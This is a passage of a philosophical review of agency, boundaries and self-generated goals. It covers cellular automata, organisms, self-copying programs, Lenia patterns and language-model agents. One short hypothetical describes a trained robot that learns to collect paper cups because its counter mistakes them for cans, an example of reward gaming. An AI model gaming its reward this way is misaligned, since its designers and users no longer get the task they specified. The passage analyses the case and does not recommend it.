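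The network also contains enough information to reconstruct the glider's shape. Each process fixes the relative positions of nine cells, and an algorithm can fit the processes together like jigsaw pieces. Beer and colleagues used the result to work out which surroundings a glider survives and what it does next in each case. Beer had already obtained the same answers by trying every possible disturbance, which *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides into those that destroy a glider and those that don't. The two methods agree, but both start from the same rules and the same idea of what a glider is.

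Beer and colleagues needed 78 cells to determine whether a glider survives the next step. These are the 5 live cells, the 17 dead cells that touch them, a ring of 24 cells around those and a second ring of 32. The second ring matters because a moving glider takes over cells from the first ring, and the next states of those cells depend partly on the second. Only about one in 786 arrangements with a glider in the middle lets it survive the next step. The cells that matter for its survival change from one step to the next and include some in the environment, so even a precisely drawn boundary doesn't enclose everything the glider depends on.

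Beer and colleagues still made several choices. They first traced the processes of a single glider in an otherwise empty grid, so they found the edge of a candidate they already had and didn't search a crowded grid for individuals. They also treated 16 arrangements as forms of the same individual, even though a moving glider soon leaves all of its original cells behind.

Whether the glider's boundary includes the 17 dead cells depends on how the processes are described. Beer and colleagues use descriptions like "this cell stays dead next to these two live cells", which would not be true without the glider, so the dead cells take part in the network. If the description were only "this cell stays dead", it would be true even without the glider, and the dead cells would fall outside the boundary. Similarly, the acidity of the water moved in or out of a cell's boundary depending on how an observer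 described it.

Whether a boundary appears also depends on the scale of description. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out every possible life of a glider in sufficiently small universes and locates these lives in a graph of all the states the whole universe can pass through. Each point in this larger graph is a complete grid, so the graph can describe everything that happens without reference to a glider.

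But there are good reasons to prefer some descriptions over others. In the Game of Life, each cell responds only to itself and its eight neighbours. Suppose an observer replaces each cell's state with a record of whether it matches the cell a thousand squares to its right. If the grid is empty far enough away, this loses no information. But a single glider now appears as two identical patterns a thousand squares apart that always move together, and the rule for updating each square has to refer to squares thousands of places away. The original cells give a much simpler account of what affects what, whether or not anyone is interested in gliders.

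Treating gliders as individuals also helps to explain larger-scale behavior. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer started with random grids, tracked how the density of gliders changed over time, and explained the changes by how gliders form, persist and are destroyed. An arbitrary grouping of cells would be unlikely to support such an explanation.

### Relative or arbitrary

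A boundary is relative to a description if changing the description can change the boundary. It is arbitrary if there is no good reason to prefer one description to another. Abel and colleagues make a strong case that many boundaries are relative, but their examples don't show that these boundaries are arbitrary.

In Bohr's example, an observer should include the stick when predicting how far a person can reach, but leave it out when identifying what maintains itself, since the stick would last just as long without the person. The observer chooses the question, but the answer then depends on the person and the stick. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept this, but they also need a reason, found in the agent itself, to treat the question about self-maintenance as the one that reveals its boundary.

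Requiring a boundary to survive every possible redescription would be too demanding, because the observer who recoded the grid could recode a map the same way and leave a mountain with no clear location. A fairer test would compare only descriptions that predict the system equally well and use variables that an experimenter can measure and change separately.

Under these conditions, the best evidence that a system sets its own boundary would be a method that repeatedly finds the same edge without help. Researchers could give the method unlabelled measurements of a living cell and the surrounding water, taken at several resolutions and with different sets of chemicals, and see whether it identified the membrane each time. The work on gliders has not gone this far. *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata* (Gaul, 2024) extended the concepts from that work to a wider family of cellular automata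 and then towards continuous space. This tests whether the concepts apply to other systems, but not whether one system keeps the same boundary under a different description.

To show that a boundary depends on an observer's choice, Abel and colleagues would need a precise definition of a frame and two equally good descriptions of one system that put its boundary in clearly different places. The robot that converts pictures to grey comes close, because both descriptions predict its behaviour equally well. But its parts don't maintain one another, so Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that it has no boundary of its own. They would find a similar result for a bacterium much harder to answer, because its parts do maintain one another.

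## Whether a system can have goals of its own

Theorists of biological autonomy think that the organisation that gives a bacterium its boundary also gives it goals. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, quotes a version of this idea from Moreno and Mossio, in which the goal is to maintain the whole organisation and the norm is whatever that organisation needs in order to exist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

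1. A bacterium exists only as long as its own activity continues.
2. Some of the things it can do help to keep that activity going, and others bring it closer to an end.
3. Measured against its continued existence, the bacterium can therefore do well or badly.
4. The bacterium's own organisation makes its existence depend on what it does, so this standard comes from the bacterium and not from a designer or an observer.

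The dispute is mostly about step 4. A stone's continued existence doesn't depend on anything the stone does, though anyone can use that existence as a standard and conclude that erosion is bad for the stone.

### Flames and storms

A candle flame depends on its own activity. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises the liquid that the wick draws up, and the burning vapour produces more heat. A hurricane also keeps itself going for a while, because the moist air it draws in releases heat as it rises, which draws in more air. The argument that a bacterium has the goal of staying alive therefore seems to imply that a flame has the goal of staying lit.

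As Fulda explains, organisational theorists distinguish cells from flames and hurricanes by their internal organisation. A candle's wick and solid wax guide the burning, but the flame consumes them without rebuilding them. A hurricane is closer to a cell, since its shape guides the wind and the wind maintains that shape. But closure of constraints, in Montévil and Mossio's sense, requires several constraints that each depend on another, and the hurricane seems to have only one.

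A second reply uses Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity, which requires a system to regulate itself according to whether its conditions are improving. A bacterium can change how it swims when it has enough food, but a flame doesn't do anything different when the wax runs low. Apart from excluding flames, the requirement is justified because the difference between better and worse conditions helps explain what an adaptive system does, whereas with a flame only an observer makes that comparison.

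### Actions that cost the actor its life

The opposite problem is that the argument may exclude too much. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting can't serve the bee's own survival. Fulda gives the example of neutrophils, white blood cells that chase bacteria much as an amoeba chases prey, but do so to protect the animal they belong to. Some cells also destroy themselves when the body needs them to.

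A defender can assign the norm to a larger system. A neutrophil is part of an animal that maintains itself, and a bee is part of a colony whose members depend on one another. This works well for the neutrophil but is more awkward for the bee, because the bee then acts for a goal that belongs to the colony, and the defender has to show that the colony is a closed organisation.

Reproduction is harder to accommodate. A salmon that dies after spawning hasn't maintained itself or any group it lives in. A defender of the argument could treat parents and offspring as a single organisation lasting many generations, but that organisation looks a lot like a lineage shaped by natural selection, and the argument was supposed to rely only on present organisation.

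Most failures are also much less serious than death. An animal can fail to reach a goal, such as catching an insect or lowering its temperature slightly, and go on living. Fulda argues that the organisational account can't describe such failures because it makes norms all-or-nothing, so that a system either meets its conditions of existence or stops existing.

### Alive but dying

*Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) answers part of this objection with a mathematical treatment of survival. It starts by modelling an organism as a set of changing quantities, some of which must stay within limits for the organism to live. The states within these limits make up its viability region. The organism dies when its state reaches the edge of this region while moving outwards, and its equations stop applying at that point.

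A made-up organism with a single quantity, an energy reserve $x$, shows how this works. Suppose that it lives only while $x$ is between 1 and 10, and that in its present surroundings the reserve changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x-3)(8-x).$$

| Starting reserve | What happens | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls to 1, and the organism dies | Transiently viable |
| 3 | Stays at 3, but the slightest disturbance moves it away | Asymptotically viable, but not robustly |
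| 5 | Rises towards 8 | Robustly asymptotically viable |
| 9 | Falls towards 8 | Robustly asymptotically viable |

An organism with a reserve of 2 is alive and within its limits, but it will die unless something changes. McShaffrey and Beer distinguish dying, a process that happens inside the viability region, from death, the moment the organism leaves that region. A theorist can therefore say that things are going badly for an organism before it stops existing. Missing an insect, for example, might lower the reserve from 5 to 4, leaving less room for further misses.

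The classification doesn't rank reserves of 5 and 9, since the organism survives either way. More importantly, the modeller supplies the limits. The same mathematics would apply to a room if someone declared it "dead" below 18 degrees. The mathematics describes how a system's behaviour relates to a set of limits, but the claim that those limits belong to the system has to be based on how the system is organised.

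### Persisting as a fact and as a standard

Critics can accept all of this and still object that a bacterium's need for sugar is only a fact about causes. Without sugar the bacterium will break down, but that doesn't mean it ought to find sugar, any more than a hurricane ought to stay over warm water.

Fulda develops this objection by comparing two kinds of dependence. Survival depends causally on certain activities if the organism would die without them. Means depend on goals through what Fulda, following Aristotle, calls hypothetical necessity: if reaching the goal had required a different action, the system would have done that instead. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for example, turns whichever way the gazelle turns. Saying that the cheetah needs food leaves out this pattern. An organism can also need something without pursuing it. Bacteria need the water around them to stay liquid, but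 they do nothing to keep it from freezing.

Fulda suggests a response for the organisational theorist, who can admit that the account explains purposes by causes, deny that this reduces them to mere mechanism, and add that a scientific analysis needn't preserve everything people ordinarily mean by a purpose. On this more modest account, the theorist doesn't have to show that a bacterium's persistence is good. The theorist can also explain why the relevant standard is persistence and not the bacterium's effect on the acidity of the water, since a bacterium that fails to persist no longer exists to meet any standard.

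Fulda's solution has two stages. The first defines a goal by behaviour, as a state that a system tends to reach despite disturbances by responding differently in different circumstances. The second uses closure of constraints to explain how this behaviour is physically possible. But a guided missile also fits the behavioural definition, since it reaches its target despite disturbances and changes course when the target does. Fulda excludes missiles because their designers determined their goals, so behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a system's own goals from assigned ones.

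### Acting as if

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha is more cautious about calling organisms themselves agents. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, he distinguishes the claim that organisms are real agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. He thinks "agency" is often only a grander name for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have always recognised.

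James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, goes further in the same essay. He accepts that organisms are goal-directed, but explains this as an adaptation that evolved by natural selection. In his view, the goal is the aspect of fitness that the behaviour serves. He argues that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their states of mind. In 2025 he and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work they criticised, replied that she and her colleagues treat agency as a physical outcome of natural processes that involves no conscious desire, and that its presence in organisms is a testable hypothesis.

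The essay partly agrees with Sultan. It argues that a hare fleeing from a fox is really trying to escape, and that it didn't have that goal before the fox appeared. This shows that the hare can form new short-term goals, but a chess program also starts to defend its queen only when something attacks it. Okasha could describe both behaviors as plasticity.

The experiments on bacterial chemotaxis are better evidence against a purely "as if" reading. Some bacteria stopped swimming towards a food when experimenters blocked their ability to metabolise it. An account that connects the bacteria's behaviour to their metabolism predicts this, but knowing only that they acted as if they wanted the food gives no particular reason to expect it. Okasha could still call the result plasticity, but this plasticity depends on what keeps the bacterium alive.

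### Origins and present organisation

Suppose chemists build a bacterium from chemicals, molecule for molecule the same as a wild one. Both swim towards sugar, repair their membranes and die under the same conditions. If norms come from present organisation, both bacteria have them, whether or not they had a designer. If the chemists built theirs to clean up an oil spill, it would have that designer-assigned goal as well as its own.

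Domesticated animals are a more realistic example. Farmers have bred sheep for their wool for thousands of years, but a sheep still looks for grass because it has to eat, whether or not anyone wants the wool. Being designed therefore doesn't seem to prevent a system from having goals of its own, provided that it maintains itself.

Another tradition in philosophy bases functions on history. On this view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. DiFrisco's explanation of goals is similar. The historical view easily explains malfunction, since a heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump, whatever it contributes now. But it implies that no part of the newly built bacterium has a biological function, even though each part does exactly what its wild counterpart does.

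The two views also disagree about machine learning. Training adjusts a policy many times and keeps the changes that increase its reward. As in natural selection, a feature of the policy is there because of what that feature did earlier. But training usually adjusts one policy step by step, while natural selection acts on a population of organisms that reproduce. Someone who thinks the two processes are similar enough can say that the features of a trained policy have functions.

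| System | Functions from a history of selection | Norms from present organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wild bacterium | Yes | Yes |
| Newly built copy of it | No | Yes |
| Policy after training | Yes, if training counts as selection | No |
| Candle flame | No | No, if closure needs several constraints |

Training may give a behavior a function that the designer didn't intend. Suppose the can-collecting robot learns in an office full of paper cups, and its counter registers the cups as cans. The robot learns to pick up cups because this raised its reward. On the historical view, the function of this habit is to make the counter go up, although the designer wanted cans. Nobody intended the robot to have this goal, but that doesn't make the goal its own, since the habit came from a reward that a person specified and contributes nothing to the robot's upkeep.

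Evolution works without anyone choosing a criterion. Organisms that survive and reproduce become more common, so natural selection tends to favour those that keep themselves going at least until they reproduce. In training, a person can choose any criterion, and the policy's stored numbers remain on a disk whether or not the computer ever runs it again. This difference is a better reason to treat organisms and policies differently than having a history, since both have one.

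Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, draw a similar line, on a spectrum from structural self-organisation, in which a system forms patterns, to teleological self-organisation, in which its own regulation generates the constraints that guide it. They put trained neural networks at the structural end because people assign the networks' objectives. At the teleological end they put the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down the genes it uses for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. Bacteria can evolve to weaken this link if the two changes stop occurring together. But this example also involves history, because evolution established the link that a single bacterium acts on, much as training establishes a habit in a policy. Horibe and Suzuki's distinction therefore needs the further claim that a bacterium's response helps to sustain the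 organisation that produces it.

### Rewards that refer to no outside task

Researchers have tried to build systems that don't need a task from outside. Some reward a program for curiosity, for example whenever it fails to predict something. A robot with this reward may explore a building without anyone telling it where to go. It may also spend all its time in front of a screen of random dots, which it can never learn to predict. If the designer then changes the reward to count only surprises the robot can learn from, they are judging its behaviour by their own standard.

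Empowerment is another such reward. It measures how much influence a system's actions have on what it will sense later:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the action, $S'$ is what the system senses afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Take a robot on a grid that can move in four directions and sense which square it is on. In the open, its moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore leave corners.

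If the robot looks enough steps ahead, it will also avoid running out of power, because its actions have no effect once the battery is empty. It needs no reward for charging, but charging still serves a more general goal that the designer specified, which is to keep as many options open as possible. The designer also chose the actions, the sensors and how many steps to look ahead, all of which affect the result.

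A homeostatic reward looks more like a biological need. It rewards a system for bringing an internal quantity $h$ closer to a set point $h^*$:

$$r_t = |h^* - h_t| - |h^* - h_{t+1}|.$$

A robot with a battery set point of 80 per cent gets a reward of 10 for charging from 50 to 60 per cent. If the designer enters a set point of 20 per cent instead, the same charge gets −10, so the robot learns to avoid the charger. Its parts are in equally good condition in both cases. A designer can't change a bacterium's needs in this way, because its chemistry determines which conditions it can survive.

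The designer could make the set point less arbitrary by measuring the voltage at which the robot's processor fails and rewarding the robot for staying above it. The limit would then be a fact about the robot, but the robot would act on it only because of the reward, which the designer could remove while leaving the robot otherwise intact. All three methods spare the designer from specifying particular tasks, but the designer still chooses the goal at a more general level.

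### Targets that change from within

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to describe a system that sets its own targets. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent has laws of its own that help determine what it does. They intend their model to describe the fourth level.

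The model has two levels. The lower level contains physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, and these quantities determine a set of functions. The upper level contains a list of symbols that says which equations the functions should satisfy. The lower level adjusts its quantities to reduce the error in these equations, while the list changes according to its own law:

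$$x_{t+1} = p\big(x_t, \varepsilon(c_t)\big), \qquad c_{T+1} = P(c_T).$$

In this simplified form, $x$ stands for the physical quantities, $c$ for the list and $\varepsilon$ for the error. For example, suppose one function multiplies a number $d$ by $a$, another adds $b$ to it, and the list requires that their order not matter. Adding first gives $a(d+b)$ and multiplying first gives $ad+b$, so the error is $b(a-1)$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$ the error is 4, and the lower level can remove it by moving $a$ to 1 or $b$ to 0. If the list then changes to require that the two functions be equal, the system has a new target, although nothing outside it has changed.

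Ohmura and colleagues argue that behaviour in such a system doesn't follow from the laws of the lower level alone, and that the law $P$ plays the role of the "I" that starts an action. But a modeller can treat $x$ and $c$ together as the state of one system with one law. The same kind of rewriting turned modulation into ordinary coupling in the cell membrane example. A program that works through a stored list of set points also has the structure they describe, even though its programmer wrote both the list and the rule for moving through it.

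The model also presupposes a distinction between the system and its environment. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how "meaningful" goals arise inside a system. This is a large gap, because a random number generator could also change the list. The model explains how a target could change from within, but not why reaching one target would be better for the system than another.

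In an essay in *Biological Theory*, Richard Watson measures a system's agency by how well it resolves frustrations among its parts, and in particular by whether it can accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. Parts are frustrated when the conditions that suit each of them can't all hold at once. Suppose three of the relations in a network are unsatisfied. Any single change would raise the number to four, but a second change would then bring it down to zero. If the parts make only changes that bring immediate improvement, the system will stay at three, so a system that reaches zero has achieved something its parts would not have achieved that way.

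Watson suggests that this ability can belong to the system, and not to its designer, if it depends on knowledge the system has acquired through experience. What happens to the parts changes the relationships among them without any reward function for the whole system, so this goes further than empowerment or homeostatic reward. But the account still needs something to count as frustration for the parts. In an organism, the parts are living cells with needs, while in an artificial network, a designer might specify what counts as frustration by choosing how the parts respond to one another.

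### Programs that copy themselves

Some experiments leave out the task as well as the reward. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They used an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result, splits it again and returns the halves to the soup. Since instructions and data share the same string, a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing scores the programs, and their number never changes.

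In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds (epochs). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers with a measure based on how much a standard compression program could shorten the soup, since many copies of one string compress well. They then varied the conditions to find out where the self-copying programs came from.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
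|---|---|---|
| Random, with a few random mutations | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with no mutations and fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written copier | 128 | 22% |

The second row shows that mutations weren't necessary, and the third suggests that the random starting strings rarely contained a copier that could take over. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

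A later study with some of the same authors qualifies this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single copier before it has spread. The detector runs a program next to random noise, repeats this along a chain of five copies, runs the whole test several times, and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same. A score of 48 or more counts as copying. They then compared the interacting soup with simply generating random programs and testing each one.

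| Method | Programs tested before the first copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction beats blind guessing by a factor of about six, but guessing with a suitable mix of bytes beats interaction by a factor of more than fifty. Knierim and colleagues put the second factor at roughly 25, apparently because they compare programs with interactions, and each interaction tests two programs. The advantage remained when they changed only one byte in 200 at each step, as long as they used the best mix. A copier still needs interaction to spread. When they stopped programs from assembling long strings out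 of pieces copied earlier, copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

These results show that a kind of program can persist without anyone wanting it to. The lineage persists, but a single copy doesn't maintain itself. It sits idle in the computer's memory until another program overwrites it, which happens often enough that most of the hand-written copiers failed to take over. Once copiers have spread, their copying loops are there because earlier loops copied themselves, so on the historical view, those loops have a function that no experimenter assigned.

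Self-copying programs are poor candidates for agents. The simplest ones run the same loop whatever program they are next to, and use that program only as space to copy themselves into. They don't regulate anything, and the norm of copying successfully seems to apply to the lineage more than to any single program.

Although the experimenters didn't select the programs, they did choose the environment the programs ran in. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter, which determines what each instruction does, is fixed. The language also has instructions for copying a byte. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no copiers appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long. No copiers appeared in a variant of the language with a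 25-byte copier either. In both languages, copiers quickly took over if the researchers inserted one. In the 2026 experiments, the experimenters intervened more directly by adjusting the mix of bytes, using their knowledge of which ones a copier needs.

### Patterns that survive obstacles

Lenia is a continuous cellular automaton similar to the Game of Life, but each cell has a value between 0 and 1 and responds to a wider neighbourhood. Some of its rules produce compact patterns that glide across the grid, but most of the known gliding patterns fell apart when they hit something. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for rules that produce sturdier patterns in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*. The published version (2025) defines sensorimotor agency as a system's ability to form its own body, maintain itself as an individual, and behave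 effectively in its surroundings.

Their search picks a target position on the grid, runs Lenia from a starting pattern for 50 steps, and measures how much the final state differs from a disc at the target. It then changes both the rule and the starting pattern slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process with targets further away. The right-hand half of the grid contains randomly placed obstacles, so patterns that reach distant targets have to survive collisions. The method comes from research on how children explore out of curiosity. The search generates its own targets, but people decided that each target would be a position.

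After the search, an "agency filter" rejects patterns that vanish, spread over the grid or break into pieces, and another filter rejects those that don't move. Hamon and colleagues compared ten runs of the search with a random search limited to the same number of simulations, about 117,000.

| | Directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Of these, patterns that survive obstacles more than 95 per cent of the time | 261 | 20 |

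The directed search found 16 times as many moving patterns, and its best ones moved faster among obstacles. A smaller share of its moving patterns were robust (54 per cent compared with 67 per cent), but 30 patterns are too few to conclude much from the difference. The best patterns also survived conditions that were not part of the search, such as grids with up to 48 obstacles and cells that updated at irregular times, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

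These patterns maintain themselves in a stronger sense than a copied program does. A Lenia pattern moves by growing new cells at the front while those at the back die, so it lasts only while growth and decay stay in balance. It can recover its shape and change direction after an obstacle damages it, even though no central part controls the rest. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which describes a version of Lenia that conserves total matter, calls such patterns autonomous in the enactive sense. Di Paolo and Thompson's doubts about software apply here too, because the computer updates every cell whether or not the pattern survives.

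It is less clear whether turning away from an obstacle serves a norm of the pattern's own. The turn helps the pattern survive, but it follows from the same fixed rule as everything else on the grid. If contact with obstacles became beneficial, the pattern would still turn away. Only the search that produced the pattern would adapt and so pass Kenton and colleagues' test. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) examines Lenia creatures in more detail by hiding information from four of them and observing how well they cope in unfamiliar surroundings. It treats agency as a matter of degree, measured by how competently a system forms and pursues goals.

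People chose the targets, obstacles and filters in Hamon and colleagues' experiment. The targets and obstacles shaped the patterns that the directed search found, because the search changed the rules until the patterns did better, while the filters only determined which patterns the researchers kept. The random search didn't push the rules towards any target, so the 20 robust patterns it found would have moved and recovered in the same way if nobody had been looking for them.

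## Language models and the agents built from them

Unlike a Lenia pattern, which at least has a visible outline, a system built around a language model has no obvious boundary. Its parts may run on different computers, serve many users at once and change from one task to the next.

A language model is a program that takes text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The calculation uses billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings, to make highly rated answers more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed. To produce a whole answer, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, a process called autoregression.

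Suppose a traveller asks such a system to book a train to Vienna. The software around the model sends it the request and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. This continues until the system has bought a ticket. It may also save notes in a file for next time.

### Six candidates for the agent

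At least six things in this story could be the agent.

| Candidate | What it includes | After the booking | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The stored numbers | They stay the same | They serve many conversations at once and do nothing until a computer runs them |
| One running instance | The model at work on one text | It ends | It may last only a few minutes |
| The instance with its memory and tools | Also the notes, the browser and the software that connects them | The notes remain | Other instances may use the same notes and tools |
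| The character | The helpful assistant that the text portrays | It can reappear in any conversation | One model can present many characters, and several models can present the same one |
| A group of instances | Several instances that exchange messages | It may break up or take on another task | Its members may pursue different things |
| The system with its training process or operators | Also the training procedure and the people in charge | It continues | Some of its parts are human agents already |

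Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, explain why it is hard to settle on one of these. They think anything we call an agent must meet four conditions. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents. It must remain the same agent during a session, even as it changes. It must still be the same agent when someone starts it again. And its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another. Meeting these conditions isn't enough to make something an agent, since a table could meet most of them.

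They trace the difficulty to four features of language models. The model has no access to earlier conversations unless someone puts a record of them into its input. Its output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different answers. Small changes in wording can have large effects. The model also deals with everything through text, so it receives only a description of the train timetable, which may be incomplete or misleading.

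Adding notes makes the system more coherent, but Perrier and Bennett point out that notes are only more text for the same unchanged model. When two apparent agents share a model and some of their notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. An agent may also swap one set of notes for another mid-task. Tools help in one respect, because the software can log every command for an observer to follow. But several agents may use the same tool, and when an agent writes its own programs, it is hard to tell where the agent stops and its tools begin.

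Some of these difficulties apply to the weights but not to the larger units. The text of a session changes at every step and affects what comes next, so a running instance has a state even though the weights don't change. Randomness isn't a serious problem either, since bacteria also change direction partly at random and each is still counted as one organism.

Perrier and Bennett's better argument is that a description can change the thing it describes. A person remains the same person however others describe them, and a company persists through legal practice. But if someone adds "you never spend more than 50 euros" to the booking agent's instructions, the sentence both describes the agent and helps make it behave that way. Removing the sentence changes a large part of what an observer would use to recognise the agent.

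They recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after its use, and suspect that developers can increase stability only by giving up some of the model's versatility. But their claim that these systems struggle to meet any criterion of agency goes too far. A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's criterion, and a booking agent surely does too, though it is hard to say which of the six candidates has met it.

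### A library that talks

Xabier Barandiaran, one of the three philosophers who proposed the 2009 definition of agency, later applied it to language models with Almendros. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), they conclude that these models fail its conditions of individuality and normativity and partly fail its condition of interactional asymmetry.

A language model lacks individuality because it neither produces nor maintains itself. People do both, and the model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it calculates.

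The model lacks norms of its own because nothing it writes puts its existence at risk. Its standard of success came from an error measure that other people chose. As further evidence, they mention that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier answers if a user asks, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This evidence has become weaker because, as they describe elsewhere in the paper, developers now train "reasoning" models to evaluate their own work before answering, without being asked. But this training also comes from outside, so it doesn't show that the standard belongs to the model.

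They still think that human purposes shape the model's output. The model learned from texts that people wrote for reasons, so its output has the structure of purposeful writing, and later training keeps that output within limits that people find acceptable. They therefore call language models "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bound", but not purposeful.

Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous about asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to something rolling down a fixed path, though with some chance involved. But autoregression feeds each token back into the input, so the model partly creates the conditions for its next step. Engineers strengthen this effect by adding longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and exchanges with other instances. If the booking agent writes "try the night train first" in its plan, that sentence will still affect what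 it does twenty steps later. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems can go partly beyond reacting, but think they can't be genuine agents without individuality and norms.

They also observe that a chat includes a person who can ignore a bad answer or steer the conversation back. Without that person, errors accumulate. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right and can't correct mistakes, it has only about a 49 per cent chance of completing 35 steps without one. Some of the competence people see in a chat may therefore belong to the user and the model together.

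Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton can carry out a sequence of operations without supervision, but others define what the operations are for. This one holds conversations and gives people access to a vast body of writing, so Barandiaran and Almendros also call it a library that talks. The conversation can feel real because the user imagines some of the other side, as people do when they imagine talking with an absent friend, although here a machine provides the words.

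Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models may change human agency more deeply than they acquire agency themselves. Suppose a writer accepts a program's suggested ending to a sentence and considers it exactly what they meant. The intention seems to have formed partly in the writer and partly in the program. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency because it falls between forming an intention inside one's own head and extending one's thinking with a passive tool such as a notebook. In their view, the writer is still the only autonomous agent, even though the process that produced the sentence crosses the writer's boundary.

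### What a defender of machine agency can reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn a conclusion from a representation of the world. A language model can draw the same conclusion from the same forecast and tell its user to take an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that, on this view, it is hard to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi similarly described these systems as agency without intelligence. Because they draw on so much human writing, Barandiaran and Almendros instead describe them as collective intelligence without agency.

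Their objection is that functionalism counts too much as action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind isn't, and an output isn't an action just because a system produced it. A careful functionalist can agree, and reply that the booking agent differs from the wind because it has a description of its goal and compares several routes, while the wind doesn't represent the bicycle or select a way to reach it. This is a good reply if the question is whether the system pursues a goal, but it leaves open whether the goal can be the system's own, since the goal of going to Vienna came from the traveller.

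Barandiaran and Almendros would find it harder to answer an objection based on their own theory, which accepts that norms can arise from a network of habits as well as from metabolism. Much of their case concerns a model that keeps no record of what it has done, but an agent with lasting notes does keep one. Suppose such an agent checks fares every morning because its notes describe this routine, and each check adds an entry that makes the next check more likely. If the software deletes entries after a week, the routine survives only as long as the agent keeps repeating it, much as a person's habit of walking to a café fades when they stop going.

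Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that a programmer wrote the deletion rule, and that the notes would last indefinitely without it. The computer also keeps the model and the notes intact without help from the routine. But a person's brain also stays alive without the café habit. They need to explain why depending on a computer, but not on a brain, would prevent a habit from having norms. They might say that human habits help to make up a whole identity, in which one failure can threaten many other things the person cares about. An isolated fare-checking routine has nothing like that, though it is less clear that a larger network of such routines couldn't. They leave open the possibility that new forms of digital agency may appear.

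### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another, and to some other things, when they hold them accountable. On this view, agency isn't a property that a model has more or less of. It may therefore vary with the observer and the social or legal setting, and examining a system may be the wrong way to find out whether it is an agent.

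Timaite and Castelle base their account on two dimensions of agency that the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman described, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being praised or blamed, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found that all six included control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability, because it allowed for an obligation to return a favour.

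The difference matters if the booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong day. The traveller could complain to the agent, but probably wouldn't think it owed an apology or could make up for the mistake. Timaite and Castelle ask whether a user would expect an agent to return a gift. They conclude that if the idea seems absurd, the system lacks agency in the relational sense. They also report an experiment in which some people who had talked to ChatGPT attributed agency to it and others didn't.

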